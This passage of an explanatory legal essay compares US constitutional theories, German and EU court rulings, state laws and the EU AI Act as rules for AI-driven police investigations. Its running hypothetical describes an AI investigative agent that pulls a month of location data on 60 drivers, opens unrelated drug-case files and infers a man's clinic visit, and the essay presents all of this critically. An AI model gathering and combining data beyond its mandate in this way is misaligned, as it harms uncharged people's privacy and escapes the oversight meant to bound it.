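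The case was back on appeal by April 2026. In NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a group of criminal defense lawyers and its allies argue that the detective was warned the match was only a lead and "scrubbed" his statement of any mention of it. If they are right, the judge should add the list of several possible matches back to the statement, and the warrant's validity depends on what else police had. Exclusion could also remove important evidence, since the gun may well have been the one that killed the man.

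The agent's list in the warehouse case would matter to the defense even if the warrant was valid. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favors the defendant. If they charged the person the agent ranked second, the other seven names would be a list of alternative suspects, and the theories the agent dropped might show how many it tried before one fit someone. But police may regard the list as internal work product, as the Oklahoma City detective said of Longeye's output, and most defendants plead guilty before anyone argues over whether it must be disclosed.

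The clinic patient has even less chance of finding out, because police never charge him and no prosecutor owes him any evidence. A warrant could address this by requiring notice. Federal wiretap law already requires a judge to notify the people named in a wiretap order, usually within 90 days after the surveillance ends, and allows the judge to notify others whose conversations agents recorded. With a similar requirement for AI investigators, the patient would learn that software had looked into his movements, but a burglar who was still at large would also be alerted and could get rid of the tools.

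## What rules could replace or supplement the test?

Judges and scholars who think the reasonable-expectation test cannot handle new surveillance tools have proposed other rules for when police need permission. Some would look first at who owns the data, and others at how much power a tool gives the government or how much it reveals about a person. European courts already apply rules to police software that combines and analyzes records. The warehouse case is useful for testing all of these approaches because the agent worked mostly with records that police already held and reached conclusions that no record contained.

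### Who owns the data

In his Supreme Court opinion in *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch started from the Fourth Amendment's list of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". When the Amendment was adopted, he wrote, "effects" covered almost any personal property. He thought Chatrie's location data qualified because Chatrie controlled it. Chatrie's agreement with Google called it "your" information, he could edit, export or delete it, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorized access. State law also supported the claim, since Virginia's computer crime statute defines computer data as property. Gorsuch cited a Cato Institute brief that found similar laws in more than half the states.

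Gorsuch did not think it mattered that Google stored the data and could use it for some purposes. A tenant can still object when police search the apartment, and someone who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car.

Justice Alito answered that a customer has no property right in records a company keeps for its own business. He imagined a travel agency that advised Chatrie on road trips and, under their contract, kept a detailed record of them. If a grand jury had subpoenaed the agency in the 19th century, Chatrie could not have claimed that the subpoena was a search. Even if Chatrie owned Google's files, Alito wrote, "he does not 'own' historical facts about his movements", and the spreadsheet police received contained only such facts. Property law similarly distinguishes a newspaper article from the news it reports.

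The point about facts is weak when someone has to open a protected file to extract them. If police ordered a bank clerk to open a customer's safe deposit box and read out a letter, they would have searched the box even though they never touched the letter. *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a law review note written before the ruling, uses the same comparison because the depositor owns what is in the box and the bank does not. The note would keep the reasonable-expectation test and add a property test. Its model is Colorado's *Seymour* decision on keyword warrants, which recognized a user's possessory interest in search history.

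Alito's point is much stronger when the investigator is an AI, because most of the records it uses never belonged to the people they describe. In the warehouse case, the drivers could not edit or delete their plate sightings. Their banks and utilities wrote the payment records. An app's terms may have allowed it to sell their locations, and a company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes. Software inferred the clinic patient's treatment from where he had been, so he has even less claim to own that conclusion than Chatrie had to own the facts in the spreadsheet.

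*From Data to Decisions*, a law review article, tries to close this gap by arguing that AI inferences should count as "effects". It focuses mainly on political microtargeting and the government's purchases from data brokers, where an agency acquires a profile someone else made. The argument is harder to apply when a police department's own agent produces the inference, because the person would have to own something the police created. A legislature could create such a right, and Gorsuch's reliance on state statutes suggests he would give it some weight. Constitutional protection might then vary by state.

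### How much power the tool gives officials

Matthew Tokson argued in 2011 that people lose privacy only when other people see their information, but his more recent work focuses on power. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) argues that automated policing lets a few officials control a population with little help, because it makes constant monitoring cheap and removes employees who might refuse an order or report an abuse. He points to South Korea in 2024, when soldiers sent to take over the parliament did not fire on the unarmed people who blocked their way, whereas software would have carried out the order.

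Tokson therefore wants courts to assume that police will use an AI system everywhere and aggressively. Under that rule, the judge in the Norfolk case, who thought the city's network of plate readers was not yet dense enough for its use to count as a search, would have to consider what the network could become.

For AI camera systems, Tokson favors oversight by a judge but would not always require an individual warrant based on probable cause. Police could search recorded video after someone reported a crime, if they limited the search to places or people obviously implicated in it. Courts or legislatures could also restrict such searches to serious crimes and forbid the AI from generating its own crime reports. Civilian boards could decide which crimes AI systems may police, hear complaints, and approve or reject whole programs.

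Under these rules, the warehouse agent could look at who drove past the warehouses, because someone had reported the burglaries. It could not retrieve a month of movements for 60 drivers, since passing two warehouses at night does not obviously implicate anyone. It would also have to ignore a drug purchase it happened to notice. None of the rules is about inference, but they would have stopped the agent before it reached the clinic.

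Tokson also wants courts to consider whether a human controls the system and whether civilians helped write its rules. He develops these factors mainly for police robots that use force. In an investigation, human control is easy to establish on paper. The detective chose the goal and read the list, so a court could find that she was in control even though she made none of the choices in between. Civilian approval is a more useful factor, because a board can refuse a program before police use it on anyone. But a majority of the board may be willing to let police watch an unpopular minority closely.

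### Matching the justification to the intrusion

Law professor Christopher Slobogin would remove the sharp divide between searches and police conduct that needs no justification. Under the proportionality principle he defends in *Privacy at Risk* (2007) and *Virtual Searches* (2022), the more intrusive the police action, the stronger the justification must be. His proposed tracking statute would require probable cause after 48 hours and reasonable suspicion before that, except that police could follow someone in public for up to 20 minutes in total for any legitimate law enforcement purpose.

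Slobogin would judge algorithms that select people by their hit rate, the share of selected people who turn out to be involved in the crime. The more intrusive the police action that follows, the higher the rate should be. In the warehouse case, if one burglar was among the 60 drivers, the hit rate was under 2%. That might justify glancing at a few nights of plate sightings, but not examining a month of anyone's life. The final list of eight names had a hit rate of at most 12.5%, still far too low for a house search.

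Proportionality covers combination and inference better than the property theory because it measures intrusion by what police learn. But police have to know how intrusive a step is before they take it, and the agent discovered the clinic only after examining the man's movements. A department could partly address this by ranking types of query by intrusiveness in advance, with any lookup of medical addresses near the top.

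Another objection is that Slobogin's sliding scale can also reduce protection. If a court put two hours of location data low on the scale, people would lose protection that *Chatrie* now gives them. The same scale would add some protection for card payments and utility bills, which currently have almost none. The proposal therefore looks much better as a supplement to *Chatrie* than as a replacement for it.

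### Limiting use instead of collection

A use restriction limits what the government may do with data after obtaining it lawfully. Federal law already allows the IRS to share tax returns with other agencies only for listed purposes. Alito pointed out in *Chatrie* that the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's collection of DNA from arrested people partly because a state statute limited how police could use the records.

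Ric Simmons, a law professor at Ohio State, argues in *The Mirage of Use Restrictions* (2017) that courts should not read use restrictions like these into the Fourth Amendment. He would rather regulate how the government collects information, as the Amendment traditionally has, and he thinks restrictions on later use would be hard to administer.

His reading of the cases is mostly right. The strongest cases against it, such as *Hughes* on the seized phone and *Hasbajrami* on stored emails, treated the later search as a new search rather than announcing a general limit on use. But stricter collection rules would have done little to limit the agent in the warehouse case. Police seized the phone lawfully, and nobody thinks police should need a warrant to keep their own arrest records. The agent's power came from what it did with data like this, so a collection rule would apply too early.

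Enforcement is harder with people than with software. A detective who has read a file can't forget it, and nobody can tell which memory prompted a hunch. A department can block an AI agent from opening drug-case files and log every attempt. But the logs help only if someone outside the investigation reads them, and an agency can avoid a rule by renaming the restricted activity, as the FBI's "filtering" tool shows.

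### Germany: analysis as a separate intrusion

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered police software much like the warehouse agent's. The software was Gotham, a data platform made by the American company Palantir, which the state of Hesse bought in 2017 and named hessenDATA. Hesse's legislature authorized it in 2018. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019 but had never used it.

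The Hesse platform drew on criminal records, a case management system covering all proceedings, and files kept for future investigations. It also analyzed telephone traffic data, including tower dumps, and the contents of seized phones. Victims and witnesses could appear in the files alongside suspects. About 2,100 people had access, and police used the platform in around 14,000 cases a year.

German law protects "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide how others use their personal data. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data the software processes, even if police obtained all of the data lawfully. The interference is legal only if a statute authorizes it and it is proportionate to its purpose.

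The court applied two sets of requirements, the older of which concerns reuse. Police may generally use stored data as a lead for the same task and kinds of crime it was collected for. They may use data from an intrusive measure for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means, and only if the data gives them a specific basis for further investigation. This rule is looser than *Hughes*, which required a new warrant, but the warehouse agent would still fail it because nothing in the drug suspect's phone pointed to a burglary before the agent opened it.

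The newer requirements apply to analysis itself. The German court observed that its rules on reuse came from a time when people read and linked records, so available labor limited what police could learn. Automated analysis is meant to remove that limit, and it can produce movement profiles, relationship profiles and suspicions that no record contained. Alito made a similar point about labor in *Jones*, but he was discussing the gathering of data rather than the analysis of data police already have.

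How strong the justification must be depends on which data the software may use and what methods it may apply.

| How intrusive the analysis is | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example open-ended searches or detailed personal profiles | Specific facts showing an identifiable danger, and a threat to life, liberty, national security or something similarly weighty |
| Less serious, because the statute limits the data and methods | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest |
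| No more revealing than slow work by hand | Compliance with the rules on reuse |

A simple check of one name against a database is among the least intrusive searches. The intrusion grows when police let software look for statistical patterns without starting from a known person or fact, and it is particularly serious when software rates how dangerous an individual is. Excluding biometric data, setting deletion dates and limiting who has access all reduce the intrusion. It is also smaller because software finishes in seconds and nothing happens to people who don't match. The court thus accepted part of the argument that machine reading is harmless, but only as a reason to require less justification, not to drop the requirement.

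The judges were especially wary of self-learning systems, which they wrote can refine the profiles that officers use, create new ones and keep combining them until nobody can check the result. Police may use these systems only with special procedural safeguards. A legislature that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude self-learning systems from that analysis.

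Hesse and Hamburg had set almost no limits on data or methods, and both allowed analysis as a precaution against future crimes. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. In the meantime, it imposed strict conditions on Hesse, including a written explanation in each case.

Admirers of the judgment sometimes overlook its limits. The court left in force the states' power to use the software against specific dangers, and it did not decide whether the existing safeguards were adequate for AI, because the complainants had not argued those points sufficiently. The case also concerned crime prevention, whereas the warehouse detective was investigating burglaries that had already happened. If the same scale applied to her investigation, the theft of power tools would not come close to justifying an open-ended search. A statute could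 still let her ask which cars had passed several of the warehouses. The inference about the clinic would count against the police, because the court measured the intrusion by the new knowledge the software produces.

### The EU's ruling on criteria that change themselves

The German judges cited a June 2022 decision of the EU Court of Justice, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). An EU directive requires airlines to send governments the booking data of passengers on flights into and out of the EU. Software compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive.

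The court upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. Governments may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime linked to air travel, and a person must review every match. They may keep a passenger's data beyond six months only if there is objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk. The review matters because in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that the software had been wrong about at least five out of six people it flagged.

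The court also held that "pre-determined" rules out AI "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria or their weights. Its main reason was that people might be unable to explain why such a program had flagged a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the result in court.

The warehouse agent wrote new filters from what it had found, which is close to what the court prohibited. The language model inside it stays the same from one case to the next, so a vendor could correctly say that the agent is not self-learning in the technical sense. That would not address the concern in both rulings, because an agent with a fixed model can still create a new profile in the middle of an investigation and discard it an hour later. A statute would cover such agents more reliably if it applied based on who sets the criteria rather than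 whether the model is still training.

The EU court returned to human review in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned general data protection law, not police work, but its reasoning would also fit a case where a detective receives a ranked list and starts at the top.

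### What German police have done since

According to Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026), the 2023 judgment set off a wave of legislation by German states and the federal government. The judgment has not made police use the software less widely. Most criticism of the new laws comes from people who want stricter limits, including the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil rights group that brought the original case.

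GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists three further complaints. Hesse rewrote its law in 2023, and GFF challenged it again in June 2024 because the legislature had left essential rules to the police. In July 2025 GFF filed a complaint against Bavaria, saying that police there had used a Palantir-based platform for at least a year without any legal basis. Both cases are pending. North Rhine-Westphalia amended its law extensively in late 2025. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint against that law in February 2026, and police there may still use Gotham.

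The main complaint is that legislatures have ignored the court's advice. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the options the court described, especially limits on which data sets are analyzed. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging the files of suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool is a serious interference before anyone analyzes it, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods or thresholds. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, also criticized vague provisions in Hesse's new law that leave the methods open, in a submission to the court (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*).

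The federal government now wants similar powers for its criminal police and border police. Rohrbach (2026) objects in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. According to GFF (2026), the bills would also let police send data to private companies to train AI. Hesse, where this began, expects its Palantir license to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026).

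### Why legislatures might do better

In *Jones*, Alito wrote that a legislature is "well situated to gauge changing public attitudes, to draw detailed lines". In *Chatrie*, he wrote that even after *Katz*, the Court had left legislatures mainly responsible for regulating new investigative methods. A legislature can set a retention period of 21 days without explaining why 20 would be unconstitutional. It can also require testing and notice to people whom police never charge, and its rules can apply before anyone has been harmed.

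Legislatures often do nothing, which weakens this argument. Congress wrote the main law on stored electronic communications in 1986. Police departments have much more political influence than the people they investigate most. City governments have been more responsive. At least 30 cities have ended or canceled plate-reader contracts since early 2025, according to NPR figures reported by Stateline.

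Courts can also push legislatures to act. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a state eavesdropping law and explained what it lacked, including limits on how long police could listen. The next year, Congress passed the Wiretap Act, which included those limits and others. The German court did much the same in 2023, in far more detail. The later German laws suggest that this method depends on the legislature's willingness to follow through, or the court's willingness to strike down a second attempt.

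### State laws already in force

Stateline, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that more than a dozen states have laws on facial recognition, drones or plate readers. These laws would have affected the warehouse agent in very different ways.

New Hampshire requires police to delete plate scans within three minutes unless a scan leads to an arrest or a citation, or matches a vehicle police are looking for. The agent would have found almost nothing there, because the burglaries took place over six weeks and police had no suspect's plate to look for. Virginia's 2025 law allows 21 days of storage and limits plate-reader searches to purposes such as criminal investigations and missing persons. Police must have reasonable suspicion that someone committed a crime, but they don't need to suspect the driver they look up. The five burglaries would satisfy that requirement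 for all 60 vehicles. The storage limit would only have shortened the agent's record of movements from a month to three weeks.

Other laws address the steps after the search. Maryland limits police facial recognition to listed crimes and does not allow a match to be the only basis for probable cause. The Kentucky judge later drew a similar rule from the Constitution. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict police purchases of personal data that would otherwise require a warrant. California and Utah require officers to disclose when they used generative AI to write a report. California also requires departments to keep the AI's first draft, which addresses the King County prosecutors' worry that nobody could tell which words were the officer's.

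Utah and California regulate the document an AI investigation produces, and the plate-reader laws regulate one source of the data it uses. None of these laws covers the steps in between, where the software combines records and chooses its next query.

### What a federal floor might contain

A federal floor would set minimum rules that states could exceed. The Regulatory Review points to model legislation on reverse searches, such as geofence and keyword searches. The legislation would require a judge's approval at each stage, under a higher standard each time. It would also limit these searches to serious felonies and require police to delete data they collected unlawfully. The staged approval resembles the stopping points in the draft warehouse warrant, but a statute would be more reliable because it wouldn't depend on each magistrate thinking to include them.

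But the model rules concern warrants, not data police already hold or records outside the Fourth Amendment, so minimum rules for AI investigators would also need to include use restrictions. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, has proposed safeguards that the constitutional theories leave out. Its framework, as Stateline describes it, calls for independent testing, enforceable purchasing standards, continued performance monitoring and a human's power to override the software. Mandatory testing would also close the loophole that *Herring* may leave for untested software.

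The White House's March 2026 recommendations for federal AI legislation would override many state AI laws and include no rules for how police use AI to search. An article in The Regulatory Review warns that states could lose their own restrictions without federal ones to replace them. That risk is real but may be smaller than the article suggests, because the December 2025 executive order that called for the recommendations exempted laws on a state government's own use of AI from the proposed override.

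### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category includes software that profiles people during a criminal investigation or evaluates the reliability of evidence. The warehouse agent would almost certainly belong in it.

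Companies that make high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, build in automatic logging and test for accuracy. Police who use such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A person can ask for an explanation if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them, though other laws may restrict that right in police matters.

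These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems like police tools and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since February 2025, the EU has banned using AI to predict, from profiling or personality traits alone, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban probably does not cover the warehouse agent, which was looking for the person behind past burglaries and also used evidence about where people had been.

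The Act would have required the department to test the agent and log its queries, but not to get a judge's permission or have a reason to suspect anyone. Those requirements have to come from constitutional law or a police statute, which is why the German complaints still matter.

In the comparison below, "inference" means that the rule counts what software concludes about a person, not only the data it reads.

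| Proposal | What triggers the rule | Who decides | Is inference covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property (Gorsuch) | Police search data the person owns | Judges, using contracts and state property law | No, unless a law makes inferences property |
| Power (Tokson) | A tool allows pervasive surveillance | Judges, with civilian boards | Indirectly, by limiting whom police may examine |
| Proportionality (Slobogin) | Any intrusion, with more justification for greater ones | Judges or legislatures | Yes, if police can foresee it |
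| Use restrictions | Police reuse data they hold | Mostly legislatures | Yes, if the rule names it |
| German judgment (2023) | Software analyzes personal data | Legislatures, within limits the court sets | Yes |
| EU passenger-data ruling (2022) | Software screens all passengers | Judges, interpreting a directive | Partly, through fixed criteria and human review |
| State plate-reader laws | Police store or search plate data | State legislatures | No |
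| EU AI Act | Police use a high-risk type of AI | EU lawmakers and national regulators | Partly, through testing, logs and oversight |
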